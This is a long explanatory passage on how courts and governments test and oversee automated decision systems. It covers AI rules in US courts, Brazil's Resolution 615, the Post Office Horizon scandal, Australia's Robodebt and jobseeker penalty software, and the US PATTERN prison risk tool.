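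Under this arrangement, the person who uses AI reviews each piece of text. The rule sets no date for reassessing the tool itself and does not require courts to publish error rates. A court can ban generative AI or end a contract, but no set level of failure requires it to do so. The quarterly evaluation in Los Angeles goes further than the rule, although court leaders conduct it, choose the criteria and decide what to disclose.

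The federal courts have disclosed less. The Administrative Office of the US Courts issued its first interim guidance on AI in July 2025, but the courts declined to share the text with Bloomberg Law, according to *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. The office told Grassley that judges are accountable for all the work they perform with AI. The New Jersey judge's reply added that the office allows the use of AI and experimentation with it. Neither statement includes a timetable for testing a tool, a trigger for retesting it or a procedure for withdrawing it.

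The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit organisation, advises state courts on generative AI. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), guidelines from a group that includes two state appeal judges, Scott Schlegel and Samuel Thumma, gives general advice to state and federal judges. Neither the center nor the group can order a court to retest a tool, publish the result or stop using it, so the court or judge receiving the advice decides whether to review a tool.

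*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure system, controlled by the judiciary, in which courts can test the newest models. Courts could then run their own tests instead of relying on the supplier's. Someone would still have to decide how often to repeat the tests and what result would rule a model out.

Brazil has gone further than the American courts in making courts themselves responsible for reviewing their AI tools. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça (National Council of Justice), which supervises the administration of most of the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. Under the resolution, courts must register their AI systems on a national platform called Sinapses and assess each system's risk. High-risk systems require an impact assessment, regular audits and continuous monitoring. A national committee on AI in the judiciary oversees the rules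 and can change the risk category a court has assigned.

The resolution also requires a court to stop using a system if the court finds discriminatory bias in it and can't remove that bias. In most American courts, the court or an individual judge would decide whether to stop. However, Brazil's courts still do much of the assessment themselves, and a duty to audit doesn't guarantee that there will be enough trained auditors or that audits will be thorough.

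Brazil also requires a court's internal system to record automatically when a judge uses generative AI to help write a decision. The judge may choose whether to mention it in the text, so the parties may not find out. But if someone later discovers a fault in the tool, an auditor could use the log to find the affected decisions. That would be very difficult in Los Angeles if the court kept no record of which rulings began as AI drafts.

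## The Post Office accounting system and the English courts

Horizon was accounting software, not AI. The Post Office introduced it in 1999 for its branches across the United Kingdom. It matters here because the criminal courts relied on its records for about 16 years without testing the system. Prosecutors presented the records as evidence, so the courts never had to decide whether to adopt Horizon, which would have been an occasion to ask whether it worked. For most of that time, the law let them assume that it did.

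Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into what followed and published the first volume of his report in July 2025. According to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, he found that about 1,000 people in the UK had been prosecuted and convicted. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* gives 1,000 as the number prosecuted, of whom 50 to 60 were not convicted. By either account, about 19 in 20 prosecutions succeeded. About 236 people went to prison, and Williams saw a real possibility that Horizon contributed to 13 suicides.

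### From a shortfall to a criminal charge

Subpostmasters run most Post Office branches as self-employed people under contract. Their staff entered each sale, payment and withdrawal into Horizon, which calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted what was there. If the count came to less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall. A shortfall looked the same to the subpostmaster whether someone had stolen money, someone had mistyped an amount, or the software had recorded a delivery of cash twice.

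The usual contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, and for any losses their assistants caused. The Post Office treated this as liability for every shortfall that subpostmasters could not explain. Many paid the shortfalls from their savings. Each payment made the accounts balance again, which removed the clearest sign that something was wrong with the software.

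Others could not pay. They had to confirm their accounts to keep trading, and some declared cash they did not have in the hope that the missing money would turn up. That exposed them to a charge of false accounting, even if the shortfall had never been real. The Post Office could also allege theft, using Horizon's records as evidence that money was missing. It brought most of the English cases itself, under the general right to bring a private prosecution, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

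The Post Office charged Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, with stealing about £36,000. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office dropped the theft charge. Because she pleaded guilty, there was no trial, and nobody had to show in court that Horizon's figures were right.

### The presumption that computers work properly

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer record inadmissible unless the party relying on it could show two things. The section, quoted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), first required that there be no reasonable grounds for thinking the record inaccurate because someone had misused the computer. It also required that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the record's accuracy.

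A certificate signed by someone responsible for the computer's operation could be enough to meet the duty. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a witness who gave this evidence in person need not be a computer expert.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. It thought most computer errors were either easy to spot or caused by data entry mistakes, which section 69 did little to catch. It also thought certification was becoming harder as systems grew more complex, especially for a party whose evidence came from someone else's computer. It concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose", Law Gazette reports. Parliament repealed the section in a 1999 Act, and the repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

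The courts then fell back on a common law presumption that a computer was operating correctly at the time in question, so the prosecution could produce a record without proving that the software was sound. A defendant who disputed the record had to show that the software might not have been working correctly. The prosecution then had to prove that it had been. The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but where the only sign of missing money was a Horizon balance, it relied mostly on that record to do so.

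The presumption grew out of an older one about mechanical instruments, and it suits software less well. A complex program can work properly almost all the time and still be wrong in the cases that reach a court. Suppose a network has 10,000 branches. In one year, a software fault creates a large false shortfall at 10 of them, and theft creates a real one at 20. The software has worked properly at 99.9% of branches, yet a third of the large shortfalls are false. A court therefore can't determine whether a particular shortfall is real from the system's general reliability alone.

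The presumption's contribution to the convictions is disputed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. Lawyers may have taken it for granted or advised clients to plead guilty because of it, but neither would appear in a judgment. It is also doubtful that keeping section 69 would have stopped the prosecutions. After its repeal, staff at Fujitsu, which supplied and ran Horizon, kept the section's wording in their standard witness statements, declaring that, to the best of their knowledge, the computer had been operating properly. A court applying section 69 could well have accepted that declaration.

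### Raising a doubt without the error logs

In an account in Computer Weekly, the barrister Paul Marshall explained that defendants had to tell a jury what was wrong with Horizon when they could only point to their shortfalls. Fujitsu held the useful records: a Known Error Log (a database of faults and how to deal with them), reports on individual incidents, and a detailed record of each branch's transactions. Subpostmasters could see only part of their own branch's figures.

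Prosecutors must disclose anything that might help the defence, but a defendant who thinks they have held something back has to explain what it is and why it matters. That was hard for a subpostmaster who did not know that an error log existed. Many subpostmasters also recalled Post Office helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the same problem. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could count the unexplained shortfalls, so a defendant could not show that there were hundreds, which would have suggested a fault in the system rather than her own carelessness or dishonesty.

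Two trials show how hard it was to challenge Horizon's figures. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, over a shortfall of about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer and represented himself. In 2007 the judge found against him, and legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had a lawyer and a computer expert when she stood trial for theft in 2010. Her expert suggested ways Horizon might have gone wrong but did not have the data to show that it had. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

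Shortly before Misra's trial, staff at the Post Office and Fujitsu discussed a bug that caused errors in some branches' accounts that subpostmasters could not see, but nobody told Misra's lawyers. The bug was in Horizon Online, the version that replaced the original "Legacy Horizon" in 2010, so it could not have caused her shortfall. But her expert had no proven example of Horizon misstating a branch's accounts, and this bug would have given the jury one.

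### Warnings and reviews inside the Post Office

Williams concluded that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew, or at least should have known, that Legacy Horizon was capable of error. The Independent reports that some employees also knew of bugs in Horizon Online. According to City AM, Fujitsu staff knew that the system had "bugs, errors and defects". Fujitsu's monitoring therefore found faults, but its findings did not reach the courts relying on the figures.

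The Post Office also looked into Horizon several times. In August 2010, two months before Misra's trial began, a senior manager named Rod Ismay wrote an internal report on subpostmasters' complaints. He set out the reasons for confidence in Horizon but included very little of the evidence against it. He also advised against an independent review, partly because any sign that the Post Office doubted Horizon might force it to halt its prosecutions.

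Under pressure from members of parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012. Their 2013 interim report found no evidence so far of system-wide problems, but it disclosed two defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office took the first finding as support for Horizon. It ended Second Sight's contract in 2015, as the firm was completing a much more critical report.

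One review did have an effect, but only on future cases. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in its prosecutions had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. After that the Post Office brought far fewer prosecutions. Its lawyers re-examined some older cases, but the people already convicted did not learn of Clarke's advice until late 2020. In 2016 another barrister, Jonathan Swift, reviewed the Post Office's handling of complaints for its new chairman and recommended more work on whether Fujitsu could alter branch accounts. The Post Office stopped that work on legal advice when subpostmasters sued.

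These reviews differed in quality, but the Post Office commissioned all of them, controlled who saw the results and decided what to do next. Each conviction gave it more reason not to look for faults in Horizon, and by 2010 admitting that the system could produce false shortfalls would have called hundreds of convictions into question. The Dutch probation service had no such history to defend when it rejected the 2020 warning about OxRec.

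### How reliance on Horizon ended

Alan Bates, who ran a branch in north Wales, began disputing Horizon's figures in 2000 and lost his contract in 2003. In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and others with similar experiences came forward. Bates and some of them founded a campaign group later that year. People across the country could then compare their shortfalls, which no defendant had been able to do alone.

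The courts did not examine the software itself until ten years later, when 555 claimants sued the Post Office in the High Court. In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the usual contract did not make subpostmasters liable for every shortfall. In December he found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Legacy Horizon was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

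Unlike Castleton and Misra, the claimants had outside investors to pay for their lawyers and an expert, and a court order for the disclosure of thousands of entries from the Known Error Log. The expert could then match recorded bugs with dates and branches. The Post Office settled for about £58 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal fees, City AM reports.

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew, and that the prosecutions were an abuse of process. Other appeals followed slowly, one person at a time. In January 2024 a television drama about Bates drew millions of viewers, and in May Parliament passed an Act to quash the remaining convictions together. According to Flinders in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response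 to Capture appeals*, the government planned to quash about 900 convictions, after more than 100 successful appeals.

By early 2026, the Act had quashed 611 convictions, according to a parliamentary committee report summarised in The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). Another 174 people had not answered letters requesting information about their cases, and a lawyer for claimants thought many of them were too traumatised or mistrustful to reply. The compensation schemes had paid about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, and 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer.

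The Act does not cover Capture, a simpler accounting program that some branches used in the 1990s, before Horizon. Forensic investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had also caused shortfalls, and Flinders reports 29 known prosecutions of its users. Patricia Owen, one of those prosecuted, was convicted in 1998 of stealing £6,000. She died in 2003, and her case went to the Court of Appeal in October 2025. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that the Post Office was opposing the Capture appeals in June 2026. Capture users have less chance of proving a fault than Horizon users, since few people keep business records for more than 25 years.

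### Should prosecutors have to prove reliability?

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still suitable. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as the output of accounting programs, fraud detection systems and AI, and to exclude evidence that a device only records, such as text messages and photographs. The ministry also excluded breathalyser readouts, although a breathalyser uses software to calculate a result from a sensor. It probably did so because courts deal with many driving cases.

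Campaigners had wanted a change in the law, not more questions. In a Lords debate the following week, one of them called the exercise "a backward step" (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*). A year later Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69. She argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases, and that a lone defendant could not inspect a company's system (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the amendment in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), also citing the risks from AI and deepfakes.

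The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption could be an enormous obstacle for defendants, but she thought the change was too broad. Courts use computer records every day, including phone messages, vehicle licensing printouts, medical notes and police records of past convictions. She said that making prosecutors prove that each of these systems worked could bring the criminal courts "to a standstill". She saw a much better case for a rule limited to convictions that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026)).

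Her concern is reasonable for section 69 as Parliament wrote it in 1984, when courts saw far fewer digital records. Critics reply that other countries manage with stricter rules. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for subpostmasters since he was an MP, cited Levitt's own letter, which said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict procedure for authentication. He said their courts had not ground to a halt. But authentication would not have helped much with Horizon, because a printout can be a genuine, unaltered copy of what the system recorded and still show money that never existed. The German rule, as Levitt described it, is more relevant because it requires testing the system itself.

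Restoring section 69 may also not solve the problem, because it was in force when the court convicted Owen in 1998. If the Court of Appeal finds that conviction unsafe because of Capture, the old duty will have failed in at least one case of the same kind.

In March 2026 Chakrabarti proposed a narrower amendment. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Routine phone messages and licensing records would mostly have been admitted without argument, which answers much of Levitt's objection. The amendment's weakness is that it let the court decide that a challenge would be unreasonable, as a judge in 2010 might have done after hearing only the Post Office's account of Horizon.

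Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system behind the evidence (Parallel Parliament). Some lawyers see access as the main problem and think proper disclosure by the Post Office could have prevented the convictions under the existing law. That is probably true of cases like Misra's. But disclosure depends on prosecutors recognising that an error log is relevant and being willing to hand it over, which the Post Office failed to do for years. A duty to disclose a system's known errors whenever its output is central to a charge would address this more directly than a certificate that the computer was working, without affecting routine cases.

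Chakrabarti withdrew both amendments. After meeting Levitt, Arbuthnot had the impression that she would deal with the issue through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, rather than an Act (Parallel Parliament). Lord Keen, for the Conservative opposition, also thought the presumption should go and complained that the government had already had long enough to consider it (Parallel Parliament). The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026. By early October the ministry appeared to have published neither new rules nor the promised summary of responses, and the presumption seems to remain in force.

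Arbuthnot also asked for a matching change to the Civil Procedure Rules. Without one, a business that sued someone based on a computer's figures, as the Post Office sued Castleton, could still rely on the presumption.

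## Automated welfare decisions in Australia

Like English subpostmasters, who had to explain shortfalls calculated by a computer, hundreds of thousands of people in Australia who had once claimed benefits had to disprove debts that a government computer had calculated from their average income. The scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019 and was unlawful from the start. A later system, the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other duties. Its harshest automatic penalty matched the law until 2022, when Parliament changed the law but the responsible agencies did not update the software.

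### How averaging creates a debt

Unemployment benefit in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often has only one annual total per employer. Robodebt compared the tax records with the earnings people had reported while on benefits. If the tax figure was higher, the software could spread it evenly over the year and treat the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

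Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$26,000 in total, and claims no benefit. From January to June she has no work and receives the full benefit. In this simplified example, that is A$550 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. She has received what she was due. But the software averages her income over the year, which gives A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. On that income her benefit would have been A$100 a fortnight, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total.

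The method gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But many people on benefits do casual work or have just lost a job, and for them it can easily produce a debt they don't owe.

### From a clue to the basis of a debt

Before Robodebt, staff mainly treated a mismatch with the tax records as a reason to look into a case. They could ask the employer for payroll records, and they used averaging when they could find nothing better. The Department of Human Services, now called Services Australia, handled about 20,000 such cases a year. In 2015 the government adopted the scheme as a budget measure to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report. By late 2016 the department had moved the process online and was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

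The letters asked people to confirm or correct their income. Anyone who didn't reply, or who no longer had payslips from up to six years earlier, could receive a debt based on the average. The department had stopped routinely asking employers about people's income. The law still required the government to prove that a debt existed, but in practice recipients had to disprove it. English defendants faced a similar problem because the law presumed that computers worked properly, but Australian law had no rule that let the department treat an average, or a person's silence, as proof.

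Averaging someone's income by hand would have produced the same invalid debt, so automation did not make the scheme unlawful. But it let the department repeat the mistake thousands of times a week without anyone looking at the cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the Royal Commission as calling the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm.

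In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. When the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly nine in ten.

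### Five years of warnings

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had identified the main problem before the scheme began. The Department of Human Services described the idea in a June 2014 minute that did not mention legislation as an obstacle. That November, lawyers for the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised it that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", as reported in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The government went ahead the following year without changing the law.

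More lawyers had doubts once the scheme was running. Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer at the Department of Human Services, told the inquiry that he had raised concerns in 2017. Holmes described the departmental legal advice on averaging as "about as lame as you can get" (InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023)). In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

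People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Numerous first-level decisions rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each decision bound the department only in that person's case, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on benefits. If the department had appealed, it would have risked a court ruling that applied to everyone. It could instead accept the loss, cancel that debt and keep averaging other people's incomes.

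The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also reviewed the scheme. The office's April 2017 report criticised the unclear letters and difficult website and recommended improvements. Clearer letters would have helped people respond, but the debts would still have been unlawful. The report did not settle whether averaging was lawful, and it accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department held. Ministers and officials then cited it to defend the scheme. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the Royal Commission later criticised the Ombudsman's office as well as the departments.

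The scheme ended after a recipient, Deanna Amato, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded that her debt was invalid, five years after its own lawyers had reached the same conclusion about debts calculated this way.

### One word in the jobseeker law

The Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) began in July 2018. People on unemployment benefits have to meet "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, outside companies called providers deal with most jobseekers, and Services Australia pays the benefits and decides on financial penalties. A jobseeker who misses an obligation without a valid reason gets a demerit point. After five points and two checks on whether the requirements are realistic, the jobseeker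 can enter the "Penalty Zone". There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's benefit and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

Until April 2022, the law required the government to impose the penalty if someone had no reasonable excuse for a persistent failure. Once a Services Australia officer had considered the excuse and recorded the failure, there was nothing left to decide, and the software cancelled the payment.

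An Act that took effect on 8 April 2022 changed "must" to "may", so officers now had to consider whether cancelling a payment was appropriate, even if the person had no reasonable excuse. The government's notes on the bill gave the example of a jobseeker who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day. But the software still cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded the failure, and officers continued to consider only whether the person had a reasonable excuse.

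The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that these cancellations were unlawful. Before DEWR stopped them on 4 July 2024, 985 cancellations had affected 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of people using the employment service, according to the Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

Some of these people might have lost their payments even if an officer had used the new discretion. DEWR reviewed every case and planned to compensate only those who would have kept their benefit. By December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation for 651 people, about two-thirds of the total. If its reviewers judged those cases correctly, using the discretion would have changed the outcome for most of the people affected. By then Services Australia had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each.

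The Ombudsman did not consider this process fair. People DEWR turned down had to find records up to three years old to correct the government's mistake. Those who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim.

### Why nobody changed the software

DEWR's policy staff thought the amendment would bring the law into line with existing practice, so they planned no changes to the process. They assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording, and neither team checked with the other. The lawyers later said the amended section was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

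Services Australia came close to finding the problem. When it saw a draft of the bill in April 2021, it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it expected no changes to policy or processes and understood that Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work. Services Australia raised no further concerns. It could not give the Commonwealth Ombudsman any record of how it had reached the view that its work would not be affected.

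DEWR could cite the official notes on the bill, which also said that processes would not change. But the notes described a power not to cancel a payment where a penalty was "otherwise not the appropriate response", and no officer could use that power if the software cancelled the payment first.

Both agencies' quality checks compared individual decisions with official guidance, or the software with DEWR's business rules. The guidance and the rules contained the same mistaken assumption, so the decisions passed. Monitoring would probably not have helped either. The software did the same thing on 8 April as it had the day before, so cancellations did not suddenly rise. An agency that retested its software only after changing it would have had no reason to run a test.

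Jobseekers could not easily spot the fault. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that Services Australia's letters did not adequately explain its penalty decisions. Someone who knew they had missed an appointment without a good excuse would have little reason to suspect that an officer should have made another decision.

### Ten months from discovery to pause

In September 2023, outside lawyers noticed the problem while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations without announcing it in July, nearly ten months after the first warning. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over time, about a third of them came after DEWR knew of the risk.

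The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations in September 2023 but thought the department knew enough by March 2024 to act at once. By waiting, the department left jobseekers to bear the risk that it was wrong. A temporary pause would have let some people keep a benefit they might lawfully have lost, while each unlawful cancellation took four weeks' income from someone who probably had little else. DEWR did not brief the Ombudsman's office until late November 2024.

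The department later paused other penalties too:

| Penalty | Paused from | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for persistent failures | 4 July 2024 | Still paused |
| Cancellation for not reconnecting with employment services within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed on 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation for losing a job through one's own behaviour | 5 March 2025 | Still paused |
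| Reduced payments for persistent failures | 6 March 2025 | Still paused |

Stopping the system was also difficult. After the September 2024 pause, another 45 people lost their payments because of errors in DEWR's internal processes. In February 2025 Services Australia was still warning jobseekers that their next failure might lead to a cancellation, although DEWR had paused that penalty seven months earlier.

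The 964 people include only those affected by one section of the law. Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres, estimates that the government illegally cancelled payments to about 310,000 people. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) repeats this figure and adds that the reconnection rule led to more than 80,000 cancellations in the year before its pause. The 310,000 figure comes from a campaigning organisation's own analysis, and neither DEWR nor the Ombudsman has confirmed it.

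### The outside review

In December 2024 DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte to compare the TCF's software with the law and policy. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) concluded that nobody could give assurance about the system's decisions. Deloitte found no evidence that the software had ever allowed officers to exercise discretion, and could not trace the software's rules back to the law. Years of quick fixes had added thousands of lines of duplicate and conflicting code, so any further change might cause new errors.

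DEWR's IT staff found a fault in April 2020 that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. The department corrected it and a related fault only in August and September 2023, after the two had affected 1,165 people. The repair then introduced another error, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. DEWR called such incidents "IT defects", but Deloitte found that in two of the three it examined, the software worked as its designers had intended in 2018, and the designers had misunderstood the rules. Testing the software against its specification would have missed this kind of mistake.

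The review did not cover Services Australia's systems or decisions made by officers, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). In August 2025 the Australian Financial Review revealed that the written report contained errors produced by AI, including references to works that did not exist. Deloitte repaid A$98,000 of its A$440,000 fee, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a repost of the newspaper's story. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that staff had not followed appropriate review procedures. DEWR published a corrected version of the report in October and another the following February (DEWR, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025).

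Deloitte says the first corrections did not affect its findings. This is credible for the finding about missing discretion, since the Ombudsman reached the same conclusion from the agencies' own answers and DEWR accepted it. Deloitte's account of the code is harder for outsiders to check because it relies on interviews and internal documents.

### What each failure needed

A review triggered by a change in the law could have caught the TCF fault in April 2022, or a year earlier when the agencies discussed the bill. The reviewer would have had to trace the amended section through to the point where the software cancelled a payment. A rule requiring the agencies only to consider the change would have achieved little, because they did discuss what they intended the amendment to do but did not check what the software would do under the new wording.

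The same review would not have caught Robodebt, because the relevant law did not change. It also would not have found the faults that had been in the TCF since 2018. Catching Robodebt required reassessing whether averaging was lawful, which the 2014 advice and the tribunal decisions both did. The government received the correct answer several times, but the people who gave it had no power to stop the scheme. By contrast, DEWR's secretary could pause TCF cancellations once the lawyers had found the problem, and eventually did.

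### The promised law

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and a body to monitor and audit them. The government counted 56 recommendations and accepted them all, at least in principle (Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). A consultation paper, the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*, identified 46 instances in which Acts already allowed automated decisions. Some included detailed safeguards, while others only gave permission. The consultation ended in January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025)).

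There was still no such law in late 2026. In July the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. It would require agencies to be open about where they use automation, human oversight of high-risk decisions and a right to quick review. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* cites a newer case in which, she says, an algorithm decided aged care funding for most of a year and no official could override it. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would carry out both of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation. The bill cannot pass the lower house without government votes.

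Some narrower rules already apply or soon will. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) requires departments that want a new law to consider how they will use computer systems to make decisions under it. A system may make such a decision itself only if the legislation expressly allows it. This could prompt policy staff and lawyers to have the conversation that those at DEWR never had, but only when a department is preparing a bill. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), organisations covered by federal privacy law must also describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. That will help outsiders find out which systems exist, but not whether they follow the current law.

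Parliament had already ordered a safeguard for jobseekers. The 2022 Act that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness, bias, privacy and transparency, but it set no deadline. DEWR drafted the rules, then delayed them to wait for the government-wide framework. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued them and revised them later. According to DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and has not yet issued a final version.

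On 26 October, DEWR nevertheless restarted TCF cancellations for not reconnecting and suspensions for refusing work. The Antipoverty Centre and four other organisations objected that the department had not adequately shown that its decisions would now be fair and lawful. The remaining penalties, including the cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful, are due to return in early 2027. The department's new secretary has promised to keep them paused until human decision-making is in place (Duggan, in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). Most of the A$44 million the government set aside to repair the TCF will pay for those decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). They will need software that takes no action until they decide, and instructions to consider more than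 the jobseeker's excuse.

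## Prison risk scores in the United States and Canada

The First Step Act of 2018, which ordered a risk score for US federal prisons, requires the attorney general to review and validate the tool every year and publish the results. Australia's Parliament set no deadline for the safeguards it ordered for the jobseeker system. Canada's federal prison service also had no yearly timetable, and a prisoner had to sue before the courts told it to check whether its tools worked for Indigenous people.

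### What PATTERN decides

The American score, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), classifies everyone in the custody of the Federal Bureau of Prisons as minimum, low, medium or high risk. Unless their offence disqualifies them, prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days in approved programmes or activities. Those at minimum or low risk earn 15 days if their risk does not rise over two consecutive assessments. Over 360 days of participation, they earn 180 days of credit instead of 120, so the cutoff between low and medium risk matters most.

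PATTERN has four formulas, which predict general and violent reoffending separately for men and women. General reoffending means a return to the Bureau's custody or a new arrest within three years of release, ignoring traffic offences other than drunk or drugged driving. Violent reoffending means an arrest for a suspected act of violence. Each formula adds up points for age, criminal record, misconduct in prison, completed courses and other items. The higher of a prisoner's general and violent results determines their risk category.

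Prisoners can lower their scores, but their age and criminal record limit how far. Under the points and thresholds adopted in 2022, a 25-year-old man in the top band for criminal record gets 75 points on the general formula from his age and record alone. If everything else counts in his favour, including 11 completed courses, his score falls to 53, which is still medium risk. At 30, with the same record, he could reach 39 and count as low risk.

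18 U.S.C. 3631(b)(4) requires an annual review of the tool. The review must validate the tool statistically, evaluate whether it relies on factors that can change during a sentence, and compare reoffending rates among similarly classified prisoners to find unwarranted disparities between demographic groups. The next paragraph of the law requires the department to reduce any such disparities "to the greatest extent possible".

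### The first review

The Justice Department built PATTERN in a hurry, because the Act allowed 210 days and a government shutdown took up some of them. Three outside researchers started work in April 2019, and the department released the tool that July. It revised PATTERN after public comment, and the Bureau began using version 1.2 in January 2020. In August, the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, hired two other researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to review the tool.

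They had the developers' data and program code, and by autumn they had found two kinds of errors. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes both.

The department had published scoring rules with the wrong points for three items. The women's violent formula, for example, gave up to 20 points for criminal record instead of 10. One boundary between minimum and low risk was also wrong. The Bureau scored prisoners using these rules, but the developers had used the correct points in their accuracy tests, so those tests could not have revealed the wrong points.

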